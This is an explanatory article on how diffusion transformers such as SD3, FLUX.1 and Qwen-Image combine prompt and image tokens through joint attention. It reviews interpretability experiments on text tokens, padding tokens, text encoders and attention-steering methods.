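# How diffusion transformers turn prompts into images: interpreting joint text-image attention

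## Background: from U-Nets to diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer (DiT) is a neural network that generates an image by repeatedly removing noise from a grid of image tokens, which are vectors that each represent one small square of the picture. In a text-to-image system, a text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors. The transformer then gradually turns random noise into a compressed picture that fits those vectors, and a decoder converts the compressed picture into pixels.

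The early versions of Stable Diffusion, up to and including SDXL, were built around a convolutional U-Net. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1, both from 2024, instead use a transformer in which text tokens and image tokens attend to each other, as does Qwen-Image, from 2025. Diffusion transformers (DiTs) and their variants are now a dominant family of generative architectures, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). Anyone can download the weights of several of these models, but the weights alone do not explain how a word in the prompt becomes an object in the picture.

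### From noise to a picture

A 1024 by 1024 colour image holds about 3.1 million numbers, and an image generator that works on pixels has to process them many times. Latent diffusion models avoid most of this computation by using an autoencoder, a pair of networks that researchers train first and then freeze. The encoder compresses the image into a smaller grid, called the latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into pixels. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind SD3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) shrank each side by a factor of eight and kept 16 numbers, called channels, at each position. The same image becomes a 128 by 128 by 16 latent, which holds one-twelfth as many numbers. They chose 16 channels over 4 or 8 because the decoder then restored images more accurately, and the decoder's accuracy limits the quality of the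 generated images.

Training works by spoiling latents on purpose. Take the latent $x_0$ of a training image, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, pick a timestep $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The latent $z_t$ is the clean latent $x_0$ at $t=0$ and pure noise $\epsilon$ at $t=1$. In a rectified flow, it moves between them along a straight line, whereas in older diffusion models the path curves. The velocity along this line is constant and equals $\epsilon - x_0$. The network receives $z_t$, $t$ and the prompt, and training minimises the squared error between its output $v(z_t,t)$ and that velocity.

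Generation runs the line backwards. The sampler starts from noise at $t=1$, asks the network for the velocity, takes a small step against it, and repeats until $t=0$:

$$z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta \cdot v(z_t, t)$$

A single full step would reach the image only if the prediction were perfect, since $\epsilon - (\epsilon - x_0) = x_0$. At $t=1$ the input contains no trace of any particular image, so the best possible prediction points to the average of all the images that fit the prompt, and one full step would produce a blur. A short step leaves a faint hint of one image in the latent, which the next prediction can build on. In *SHIFT*, a study of steering FLUX.1, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) ran the [dev] version for 28 steps and the [schnell] version, which its makers distilled to need fewer, for 4. The model uses the same weights at every step. The latent carries over from one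 step to the next, while the text tokens are reset to the text encoder's output each time.

The straight path only partly explains why these models improved. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulations on two datasets, and plain rectified flow had an average rank of 5.67, behind the older noise-predicting recipe at 2.88. Rectified flow ranked best, at 1.54, only after they sampled the middle timesteps, where the prediction is hardest, more often in training. Papers also differ on the direction of time. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), an unofficial account of FLUX.1 based on its source code, and the history *Image Generation Models* (2026) both put the noise at 0 and the image at 1.

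### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, so the latent has to become one. The network cuts it into patches of 2 by 2 positions and passes each patch through a linear layer. For a 1024 by 1024 image the arithmetic is

$$1024 \div 8 \div 2 = 64, \qquad 64 \times 64 = 4{,}096 \text{ image tokens,}$$

the count that Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FreeFlux*, give for FLUX.1. Each token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. In FLUX.1 it is a vector of 3,072 numbers, and a second linear layer brings the text embeddings to the same width.

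Attention moves information between tokens. Three learned linear maps turn every token into a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the sequence, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length $d$ and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once:

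$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The weighted sum is the attention output, and the matrix of weights is called an attention map. Networks run many attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own maps. Qwen-Image has 24 heads, each using vectors of 128 numbers.

A block consists of attention followed by an MLP, a small network that processes every token on its own. Neither overwrites the token. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so that for a token $x$ entering block $\ell$

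$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + \text{attention update} + \text{MLP update.}$$

At any point in the network, a token's state is its initial embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses this property to trace features through FLUX.1. It also makes experiments easier, because a researcher can remove or replace one term of the sum while the rest of the network keeps running.

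### How the text gets in

The first half of the U-Net shrinks the image grid in stages, the second half enlarges it again, and shortcuts connect stages of equal size, so the network handles coarse layout and fine texture in different places. It relies mainly on convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, and uses self-attention among image positions only at the lower resolutions. The prompt enters through separate cross-attention layers, where the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text encoder's output. Information therefore flows only from text to image, and the text vectors never change. This made the U-Net fairly easy to inspect. A cross-attention map for "dog" shows how strongly each image position draws on a fixed vector for that word, and researchers used such maps to locate objects and edit pictures.

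*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) removed the U-Net's stages. Its model, DiT, keeps the same grid of tokens from the first block to the last. The largest version, a stack of 28 identical blocks, beat every earlier diffusion model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This was good evidence that diffusion models could do without the U-Net's built-in assumptions about images. DiT took a class label, such as "golden retriever", instead of text. Peebles and Xie tried feeding in the label and timestep as extra tokens, through cross-attention, and through AdaLN modulation, in which a vector scales and shifts the activations of every block. Modulation gave the best images and needed less computation than cross-attention.

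A single vector is enough for a class label but is a poor summary of a prompt like "a red cube on top of a blue sphere". Esser and colleagues therefore gave SD3 the prompt both as a pooled embedding that contributes to the modulation and as a sequence of text tokens placed next to the image tokens. Their multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT) has separate weights for text and image tokens but processes them together in joint attention, a single operation over the concatenated sequence. This lets image tokens attend to text tokens and vice versa.

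Esser and colleagues compared this design with the alternatives on CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned images. MM-DiT clearly beat a DiT with cross-attention, which in turn beat a hybrid of U-Net and transformer. A DiT with text and image tokens in one sequence but a single set of weights came last. In this comparison, then, putting all the tokens in one sequence helped only when text and image had separate weights. Separate weights also add parameters, which may account for part of the gain. Adding a third set of weights, so that the tokens from each of two text encoders had their own, helped little.

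FLUX.1 nevertheless went back to shared weights in most of its blocks. Its first 19 blocks (0 to 18) are double-stream blocks like SD3's, with separate weights for text and image tokens. The remaining 38 (19 to 56) are single-stream blocks, which apply the same weights to both. FLUX.2 keeps this order of block types, and Black Forest Labs (2025) paired it with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Qwen-Image has 60 blocks, all double-stream, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025).

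| Model | Blocks | Text encoders | Position encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 24 (2 billion parameters) or 38 (8 billion), all double-stream | Two CLIP models and T5-XXL | Added once, at the input |
| SD3.5-medium | 24 double-stream, 13 of them with an extra image-only attention | Two CLIP models and T5-XXL | Added once, at the input |
| FLUX.1 | 19 double-stream, then 38 single-stream | T5 for the tokens, CLIP for the pooled embedding | RoPE in every block |
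| Qwen-Image | 60 double-stream | Qwen2.5-VL | MSRoPE, a variant of RoPE |
| FLUX.2 | Double-stream, then single-stream | Mistral-3 24B | RoPE in every block |

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match captions with images, and T5 is a Google language model trained on text alone. RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position.

The length of the joint sequence matters when comparing experiments. FLUX.1 reserves 512 tokens for text, so at 1024 by 1024 a block attends over 4,608 tokens, 11 percent of them text, and each head computes about 21 million attention weights. Mazur and colleagues worked at 512 by 512, where there are only 1,024 image tokens and text makes up a third of the sequence. Some newer models also compress images differently. The autoencoder in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) compresses each side sixteenfold, so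 a 1024 by 1024 image becomes a 64 by 64 grid before any patching.

Joint attention also removed the U-Net's convenient place to observe how text and image interact, because in an MM-DiT they interact in every block. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) points out that every block updates the prompt's vectors too. By block 15, the vector at the position of "dog" may hold a good deal besides "dog", including information from the image.

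### What different experiments can show

Researchers have four main ways of finding out what such a network does, and they differ in how much they reveal about cause and effect. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026), a study of FLUX.2, illustrates most of them. FLUX.2 accepts a reference picture along with the prompt, and Ge and colleagues wanted to know whether properties of that picture reach the output directly or through the text tokens.

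The method that takes the least compute is to look at the attention weights. They show which tokens a given token draws on at a particular block and timestep, but not how much each one contributes or whether that contribution affects the final image. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, explain that a token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, so a token with a moderate weight and a large value vector can contribute more than one that gets more attention.

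Probing tests what information can be read from the activations, usually by training a linear classifier on them. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point, but not that later blocks use it. Ge and colleagues ran a similar test using generated images. They took text-token activations from the middle of an editing run and fed them, in place of a prompt, to a new run with no reference picture. The resulting images showed the reference's colour in 100 percent of cases, its style in 92 percent and the identity of a person in none. They noted that this left open whether the original run had relied on the information they found.

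Ablation disables a component and compares the images before and after. It can show that the output depends on the component, but not what information the component carries. An unchanged image does not prove that the component does nothing, since another part of the network may have compensated for its loss. When Ge and colleagues stopped the text tokens from attending to the reference picture, its colour and style usually disappeared from the output. When they blocked the image tokens instead, colour and style mostly survived, but the subject's identity was not preserved.

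Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. If a property of the first image then appears in the second, the copied activations are enough to produce it, although other activations might also do so, and the result does not explain how the property got there. Ge and colleagues copied text-token activations between pairs of edits that shared an instruction but had different reference pictures and starting noise. This transferred colour and style but not identity. Patching generally supports a more specific claim than ablation because the inserted activations come from a real run. Ablation may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which may account for some of the damage to the image.

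Interventions still need a metric, and the choice of metric affects which effects count as large. Wei and colleagues altered the position encoding of FLUX.1 in one block at a time, for 250 images, and scored each result by its pixel-by-pixel similarity to the original. A low score can mean that the image is ruined, or that it is equally good but an object has moved. Ge and colleagues had a vision-language model answer yes-or-no questions about each image, which comes closer to measuring what they wanted to know but makes the result depend on that model.

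## Joint attention: how text and image tokens read each other

In joint attention, text reaches the picture through the same operation that image tokens use among themselves. Let $c$ be the matrix of text tokens that enters the attention step of a double-stream block, with one token per row, and $x$ the matrix of image tokens. Each stream uses its own weights to compute queries, keys and values, and the block then stacks the two sets:

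$$Q=\begin{bmatrix} c\,W^Q_{\text{txt}}\\ x\,W^Q_{\text{img}}\end{bmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{bmatrix} c\,W^K_{\text{txt}}\\ x\,W^K_{\text{img}}\end{bmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{bmatrix} c\,W^V_{\text{txt}}\\ x\,W^V_{\text{img}}\end{bmatrix}$$

The rest is ordinary attention, with one softmax for each row of the joined matrix. The block then splits the output into the text tokens' rows, which come first, and the image tokens' rows. Each stream passes its part through its own linear layer, adds the result to its residual stream and applies its own MLP. In a single-stream block, $W_{\text{txt}}$ and $W_{\text{img}}$ are the same matrix.

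### The four parts of the matrix

Because queries and keys both come from two kinds of token, the matrix of scores has four parts:

$$QK^\top=\begin{bmatrix}\text{T2T} & \text{T2I}\\ \text{I2T} & \text{I2I}\end{bmatrix}$$

In a label such as I2T, the first letter indicates which tokens supply the queries, and the last letter indicates which supply the keys. Information moves from the last to the first. In I2T, an image token's query is matched against the keys of text tokens, and the image token receives their values.

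Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, give the sizes for SD3. At 1024 by 1024 it has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, of which 77 come from CLIP and 256 from T5. Each head therefore computes 4,429 × 4,429 weights, about 19.6 million:

| Part | Queries from | Keys and values from | Information moves | Weights per head | Share of the matrix |
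|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2I | Image | Image | Within the image | 16,777,216 | 85.5% |
| I2T | Image | Text | Text to image | 1,363,968 | 7.0% |
| T2I | Text | Image | Image to text | 1,363,968 | 7.0% |
| T2T | Text | Text | Within the text | 110,889 | 0.6% |

Papers label these parts differently, and misreading a label can reverse the meaning of a finding. Shin and colleagues name the parts by the direction in which information flows, so their "T2I" is the part where image queries attend to text keys, which the table calls I2T. Other papers use arrows, which usually point from the source of the information to its destination. "T2I" and "I2I" are also common abbreviations for whole tasks: generating an image from text and editing an existing image. The only safe way to identify a part is to check which tokens supply the queries.

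When Shin and colleagues averaged the maps over blocks and timesteps, I2I looked much like the self-attention of a U-Net, with main components that followed the spatial layout of the picture. T2T was close to an identity matrix, meaning that each text token attended mostly to itself. I2T and T2I both link words to regions, but they behave differently because the softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1. In I2T, every image token has its own row, so a thousand image tokens can all put a high weight on "dog". In T2I, "dog" has only one row, so those thousand image tokens have to share its weight. Consistent with this, Shin and colleagues found that the I2T part (their "T2I") outlined objects more accurately in most blocks of FLUX.1.

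### One softmax, two kinds of token

For an image token $i$, the attention output is a sum over both kinds of token:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\in\text{text}}a_{ij}v_j+\sum_{k\in\text{image}}a_{ik}v_k,\qquad \sum_{j\in\text{text}}a_{ij}+\sum_{k\in\text{image}}a_{ik}=1$$

The cross-attention layer of a U-Net has no second sum, so the text weights add up to 1 on their own. In joint attention, text and image tokens share a total weight of 1, so more weight on text means less on the image. If all the scores were equal, text would get 333 / 4,429, or 7.5 percent, of an image token's attention. At 2048 by 2048, there are 16,384 image tokens, and the same prompt's share would fall to 2 percent.

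Attention scores vary, and a moderate difference is enough to offset the larger number of image tokens. If all 333 text keys get one score and all 4096 image keys get another, text receives half of the attention when its score is higher by $\ln(4096/333)\approx 2.5$. Training can produce such a gap, so the token counts alone do not show that a trained model neglects its prompt.

In *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Lv, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that, averaged over 50 samples, image tokens attend to text much more weakly in joint attention than in ordinary cross-attention. They blame this weak attention for missing objects and wrong layouts. They also object that the matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are the same at every timestep, although the prompt matters most in the first steps, when the layout forms.

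Their remedy, TACA (temperature-adjusted cross-modal attention), multiplies the scores between image queries and text keys by a factor $\gamma$ before the softmax. With $s_{ij}$ for the score after division by $\sqrt{d}$, the weight that image token $i$ gives to text token $j$ becomes

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\gamma(t)\,s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\in\text{text}}e^{\gamma(t)\,s_{ik}}+\sum_{k\in\text{image}}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

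Lv and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.2 for the first 3 of 30 steps and to 1 afterwards. In those first steps, TACA shifts weight from image to text and also concentrates the text weight on tokens that already match the query. Before normalisation, the weight of a text token with a score of 5 is multiplied by $e^{1}\approx 2.7$, that of a token with a score of 0 does not change, and that of a token with a score of −2 falls to about two-thirds.

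On its own, the change caused visible errors, such as a bowl that floated in the air. Lv and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the attention layers on 10,000 captioned images with LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to each weight matrix without changing the original weights. They scored the result on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether images match the colours, shapes, textures and relations in a prompt. The score for spatial relations rose from 0.207 to 0.241 in FLUX.1 [dev] and from 0.209 to 0.268 in SD3.5-medium. Shape scores rose by 5.9 and 2.9 percent, respectively. In a survey of 50 people comparing FLUX.1 images made with and without TACA, respondents chose the TACA image as the better match to the prompt 82 percent of the time.

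Fine-tuning alone does not explain these gains. In a smaller test with 100 prompts per category, LoRA without the new factor barely changed FLUX.1's scores (0.592 for shape, against 0.591 originally), while LoRA with $\gamma=1.2$ raised the shape score to 0.634. Raising $\gamma$ to 1.3 improved shape and spatial relations further but lowered the colour score below the original model's.

Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) independently tested TACA as a baseline in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*. On prompts that name two to six objects, TACA raised the average accuracy of FLUX.1 from 0.47 to 0.53 and that of SD3.5-medium from 0.55 to 0.58. On T2I-CompBench, the gains for shape and texture held up, but FLUX.1's colour score fell from 0.792 to 0.774. So strengthening I2T in the first steps helps with objects and layout. It is less clear whether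 the token imbalance caused the original errors, since a stronger text signal might help even a model without that imbalance.

The complaint about timesteps is weaker because, although $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are fixed, their inputs change. The latent loses noise from step to step, and AdaLN modulation rescales the activations according to the timestep before the projections. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, measured attention within and between text and image tokens in FLUX.1 [dev] over 10 prompts. Double-stream blocks mostly kept attention within each kind of token, while single-stream blocks mixed the two more. In the single-stream blocks, the flow from text to image was the largest during the first three sampling steps, and attention among image tokens was the largest after that. If this pattern is right, the trained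 model already favours text in about the same steps in which TACA adds more attention to it.

Yang and colleagues' measurement divides by the number of token pairs, so it compares a typical text token with a typical image token. If each of FLUX.1's 512 text tokens received twice as much attention as each of its 4,096 image tokens, text would score higher on this measure but still receive only 20 percent of the total attention. Their printed formula takes the queries from the text and the keys from the image (T2I), although they interpret the curve as text entering the image. The balance changes over time under either interpretation.

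### Heads in the same layer behave differently

Such averages combine many heads, but Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *DiTFastAttnV2*, found that heads differ widely even within one layer. They studied SD3 and FLUX.1 to speed them up. In the I2I part of one layer, head 10 spread its attention over almost the whole image, while heads 14 and 20 concentrated on nearby positions, within neighbourhoods of different sizes. These I2I patterns stayed nearly the same from prompt to prompt, while the three parts that involve text changed with the prompt and followed no fixed pattern. Attention also changed much more between neighbouring timesteps in head 2 than in head 21, where it hardly changed.

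Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the local heads need the rest of the image. They limited each image token to a window of nearby image tokens in heads where this barely changed the output, and kept all attention involving text. On SD3, this removed 30 percent of the attention computation, and the score from HPSv2, a model that predicts human preferences, rose from 0.2926 to 0.2943. When they also let heads whose outputs change slowly reuse earlier outputs, they removed 63 percent of the computation and the score was 0.2933. An earlier method that treats all heads in a layer alike removed 32 percent and scored 0.2839.

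Much of the long-range attention between image tokens is thus unnecessary for image quality. Removing it did change the pictures, though, and their structural similarity to the originals was about 0.6, where 1 means identical. The method never cuts attention involving text tokens, so it doesn't show how much of that attention the model needs.

Attention weights can also be a poor guide to content. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion transformers concentrate attention near the boundary between text and image tokens and at the corners of the picture, places with no special connection to the prompt. The studies of the reverse flow, from image to text, rely less on attention weights and mostly read or change the text tokens.

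### What happens to the text tokens

A U-Net has no counterpart to T2I, the part of joint attention through which an MM-DiT's text tokens get information from the image. The network's output comes only from the image tokens, and the text tokens start afresh at every step. Information that a text token gets from the image can therefore affect the picture only if a later block in the same pass brings it back to the image tokens through I2T.

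The training loss covers only the image, so text tokens receive a training signal only through their effect on image tokens. Training does not require them to keep representing the prompt. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) trained a small classifier at every layer of SD3, SD3.5-large and FLUX.1 [dev] to predict from a token's activations whether the word was a noun, an adjective, a number, a spatial relation or something else. Accuracy fell steadily with depth in all three models, and it fell fastest for spatial relations, which these models also depict worst.

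A weak classifier might fail because the information is gone or because later layers store it in a form the classifier cannot use. The follow-up experiment shows at least that the early version of the prompt is still useful in later layers. Without any training, adding text features from an early layer back into the later ones, after matching their scale and orientation, raised the overall GenEval score by 6.48 percent for SD3.5 and 5.64 percent for FLUX.1. GenEval is a benchmark that checks for requested objects, counts, colours and positions.

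Kang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, come to a similar conclusion from unusual prompts. An MM-DiT that draws "a child riding a swing" without trouble may fail at "a carrot riding a swing", although it evidently can draw a carrot and a swing. Kang and colleagues suspected that the text tokens contain the unusual combination but lie too close together for the network to use it. Their method, ToRA, moves them apart before attention, in every block and at every timestep. It decomposes the matrix of text tokens into directions,

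$$e=U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where the entries of the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ give the strength of each direction, and multiplies the largest of these entries by 1.3.

Spreading the tokens does not always help. Kang and colleagues defined the direction of the prompt's meaning as the difference between the embeddings of the prompt and of an empty prompt, and tried 500 random seeds. Spreading moved the text tokens towards that direction for about 75 percent of the seeds and away from it for the rest, where the unusual element was often missing from the picture. ToRA therefore has a second step, which rotates the weaker directions towards the prompt's meaning.

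On RareBench, a benchmark of unlikely prompts, the full method raised SD3's score for objects with an unusual property from 49.4 to 89.8, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gain was larger with human raters, from 33.3 to 85.2. Scores rose less for prompts that put several objects side by side, from 55.0 to 75.0, and least for relations between objects, from 51.2 to 60.5. An earlier method that uses a language model had already reached 89.4 on properties, but ToRA needs neither a second model nor any training.

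The large gains support the claim that the encoder's output already contains the unusual combination, since ToRA adds no new description of it. But they do not show which part of the attention matrix matters, because moving a text token changes its query, key and value together, and so affects T2T and T2I as well as I2T. The geometry is also more delicate than the idea of spreading suggests. When Kang and colleagues tried the opposite correction, removing the few strongest directions shared by SD3's tokens, the model produced almost pure noise.

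### A trace of missing objects

Text tokens also gain information as they pass through the model. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that template tokens pick up the identity of objects from the image. Baek and colleagues studied the prompt's own words and asked whether the token for "car" encodes that the car is missing from the picture.

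Baek and colleagues generated images with FLUX.1 [dev] from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and used two vision models to decide whether each object had appeared, keeping only the cases where the two agreed. This gave 822 examples covering 71 kinds of object. For each kind, the object was present in exactly half of the examples, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising the word. They then trained a linear classifier for each of the model's 1,368 attention heads to predict whether the object appeared from the key vector of its token. They used the intermediate timesteps because objects that eventually appear are mostly still absent in the early ones.

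The best head reached 91.0 percent accuracy, and 300 heads exceeded 80 percent. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, which is good evidence that the information comes from the image, because anything the text encoder supplied would be available from the first block. The prediction also follows the picture as it develops. In one example, the book became recognisable at the fourth step and the car at the fifth, and the predicted probability that each was present began to rise at those steps. In SD3.5-medium, the T5 tokens contained a similar but weaker signal, and the CLIP tokens contained almost none.

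To find out whether this signal affects the image, Baek and colleagues took the average difference between the keys of missing and present objects. They added it to the keys of every object in the prompt, in the best 300 heads and for the first 15 of 30 steps. In other words, they shifted each token towards the state it has when its object is missing. More of the objects then appeared:

| Change to the keys in FLUX.1 [dev] | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects | 5 objects | 6 objects |
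|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Towards "missing", best 300 heads | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Towards "present", best 300 heads | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Random direction, best 300 heads | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Towards "missing", worst 300 heads | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Changing a token's key changes only how much attention the token receives, so the result is less paradoxical than it looks. The shift presumably makes the token for a missing object attract more attention, so that more of its content reaches the image. In normal operation this would be a feedback loop, in which a missing object changes its token's key, the image tokens attend to that token more, and the object becomes more likely to appear. The sharp drop in the opposite direction fits this account.

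For six objects, though, the random direction produced more than half of the gain, so part of the effect comes simply from disturbing these heads. In a second, more convincing control, Baek and colleagues regenerated 100 images in which FLUX.1 had left out an object. The missing object appeared in 70 percent of cases when they shifted its token and in 14 percent when they shifted the tokens of the objects already there, so the effect depends largely on shifting the right token. The method sometimes draws more copies of an object than the prompt specified.

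Baek and colleagues used classifiers to show that the text tokens contain the information, and they shifted the keys to show that the image responds to a change in that direction. They did not cut T2I attention, so they have not shown that the loop operates in an undisturbed run.

### A picture that travels through the text

Image editing allows a cleaner test, because a reference picture can supply properties that the prompt never mentions. Ge and colleagues ran such a test on FLUX.2 Klein, a 9-billion-parameter version that needs only four steps. Their 2,875 tasks included instructions such as "draw a chair in this color", paired with a plain coloured square. If the square was green and the chair came out green, the colour had to come from the square.

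Ge and colleagues' experiments on colour, style and identity all suggest a sharp division of labour between text and image tokens. The first two columns give the percentage of edits that lost the property when they blocked one route out of the reference picture. The other three give the percentage in which copying text-token activations into a different edit also transferred the property.

| Property | Lost: text cannot read the reference | Lost: image cannot read the reference | Moved with all text tokens | Moved with padding tokens only | Moved with instruction tokens only |
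|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 86.2 | 13.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 0.4 |
| Style | 97.3 | 16.4 | 87.6 | 82.0 | 2.9 |
| Identity of a person | 45.6 | 76.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

For colour and style, T2I brings the property from the reference picture into the text tokens, and I2T passes it on to the new picture. Nearly all of this information is in the padding tokens, which contain no words, and the instruction tokens contribute almost nothing.

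Ge and colleagues also located the depth at which the transfer happens. They stopped the image tokens from reading the reference in every block up to a cutoff, then removed the reference from the computation after it. Information from the reference could therefore reach the image only through text tokens that had read it before the cutoff. A cartoon style still transferred when the cutoff came after the eighth double-stream block, and a colour still transferred when it came after the tenth single-stream block. This is the most direct evidence that information passes from the reference to the image through the text tokens, although Ge and colleagues show only individual examples and give no success rate.

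The evidence that identity bypasses the text tokens is more mixed than their summary suggests. The patching results support it, but when they blocked the text tokens from attending to the reference, the judge still found a different person in 45.6 percent of the edits. Some of these changes may occur because the text tokens normally help with general traits such as age. In one example, the girl only became younger. Blocking attention in every layer may also damage the result for reasons unrelated to whether identity passes through the text tokens.

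How far this carries over to generation from text alone is uncertain. A reference picture is free of noise from the first step, while in ordinary generation the text tokens can only read an image that is still noisy. The same test is inconclusive for Qwen-Image-Edit, the editing version of Qwen-Image, because its text encoder also receives the reference picture, so its text tokens contain visual information before they enter the first block.

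## Text encoders, padding and template tokens

The text tokens in joint attention come from text encoders, which are usually pretrained language networks left unchanged by the makers of the image generator. Many of these tokens do not correspond to any word. FLUX.1 reserves 512 text positions, so most of them hold padding when the prompt is ten words long, and Qwen-Image includes a few template tokens from its encoder's chat format. In Ge and colleagues' editing experiments, padding tokens carried nearly all of the colour information that passed through the text tokens. Whether such tokens also matter when the model receives only a prompt depends on what the encoder puts into them and what the image network adds later.

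### What each encoder supplies

CLIP processes a prompt from left to right, and its training compares only the vector at the end-of-text token with the image, so that token ends up holding most of the prompt's meaning. *Padding Tone* (Toker, Galil and colleagues, 2025) kept only this token in SDXL and blanked out the rest. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text, fell only from 0.34 to 0.30.

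T5 attends in both directions and spreads meaning across more of the tokens. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) generated images with FLUX.1 [schnell] from one T5 token at a time, with blanks in every other position. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. In 89 percent of cases, at least one token was enough to produce the whole word or phrase. In T5 that token can be at any position in the word or phrase, whereas in left-to-right encoders it is consistently the last, because only the last token can attend to all the others.

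SD3 combines both kinds of encoder. Besides the pooled vectors, its two CLIP models each supply a vector for each of 77 positions. Esser and colleagues join the two vectors at each position into one of 2,048 numbers, pad it with zeros to T5's width of 4,096, and place the T5 tokens after the CLIP tokens. Their paper describes 77 T5 tokens, while the version Shin and colleagues measured has 256. FLUX.1 takes all its tokens from T5 and uses CLIP only for the pooled vector. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 replace both encoders with a single language model, which receives the prompt inside a chat template.

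Few studies compare encoders with everything else held fixed. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *DiT-Air*, trained the same diffusion transformer on 1.5 billion image-text pairs with three different encoders:

| Encoder | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | Validation loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, reading in both directions | 70.4 | 51.4 | 0.428 |
| Language model | 72.6 | 48.6 | 0.427 |
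| T5-XXL | 65.3 | 48.0 | 0.424 |

T5 had the lowest loss but the worst benchmark scores, so loss is a poor way to compare models with different encoders. Chen and colleagues used both CLIP and a language model in their largest model. Both were Apple's own versions, so the encoder ranking may not hold for the public ones. They also found that text-only language models worked better than multimodal ones, and that combining a middle layer with one about three-quarters of the way up worked best. Qwen-Image instead uses the last layer of a multimodal model.

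### SD3 without T5

T5-XXL, one of SD3's three text encoders, has 4.7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the smaller SD3 model itself. During training, Esser and colleagues blanked each encoder independently about 46.4 percent of the time, which left the model with no prompt in about 10 percent of cases ($0.464^3 \approx 0.10$). Classifier-free guidance requires those cases because it compares predictions with and without the prompt and pushes the image towards the prompt. As a side effect, the model learned to work with any subset of its encoders, so Esser and colleagues could test what T5-XXL contributes.

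They then replaced the T5 embeddings with zeros and asked people to compare the results with those of the full model. Images made without T5 won 50 percent of the comparisons for visual quality, 46 percent for following the prompt and 38 percent for written text. Removing T5 mainly hurt spelling and very detailed scenes. A model that always had T5 during training would probably do worse without it.

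Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, kept every encoder but removed the information each word's vector had gained from the rest of the prompt. They replaced the vector for, say, "red" in second position with its average over many unrelated sentences that also have "red" in second position. The averaged vector contains the word and its position but no information about which object is red.

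SD3, FLUX.1 [schnell] and the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein, whose encoder is the language model Qwen3, mostly still worked with the stripped embedding. For most models and prompt sets, a vision-language model rated the image from the stripped embedding at least as good as the ordinary one in 65 percent or more of comparisons. It rated the ordinary image at least as good as the stripped one in 70 to 90 percent, so stripping does reduce quality. The loss was largest for written text, where the stripped version was at least as good in only 24 to 37 percent of cases, and it was also clear for long prompts. SD3 showed the same two weaknesses when T5 was removed.

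U-Nets failed almost completely, with SDXL scoring 4 percent and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scoring 0.2 percent. That comparison is a little unfair, since both get their text only from CLIP, whose end-of-text token normally summarises the whole prompt. But Spingarn and colleagues also compared a diffusion transformer and a U-Net that used the same frozen T5 on a synthetic benchmark, and the transformer still scored much higher, at 68 percent against 26. Diffusion transformers evidently do some of the combining of words themselves.

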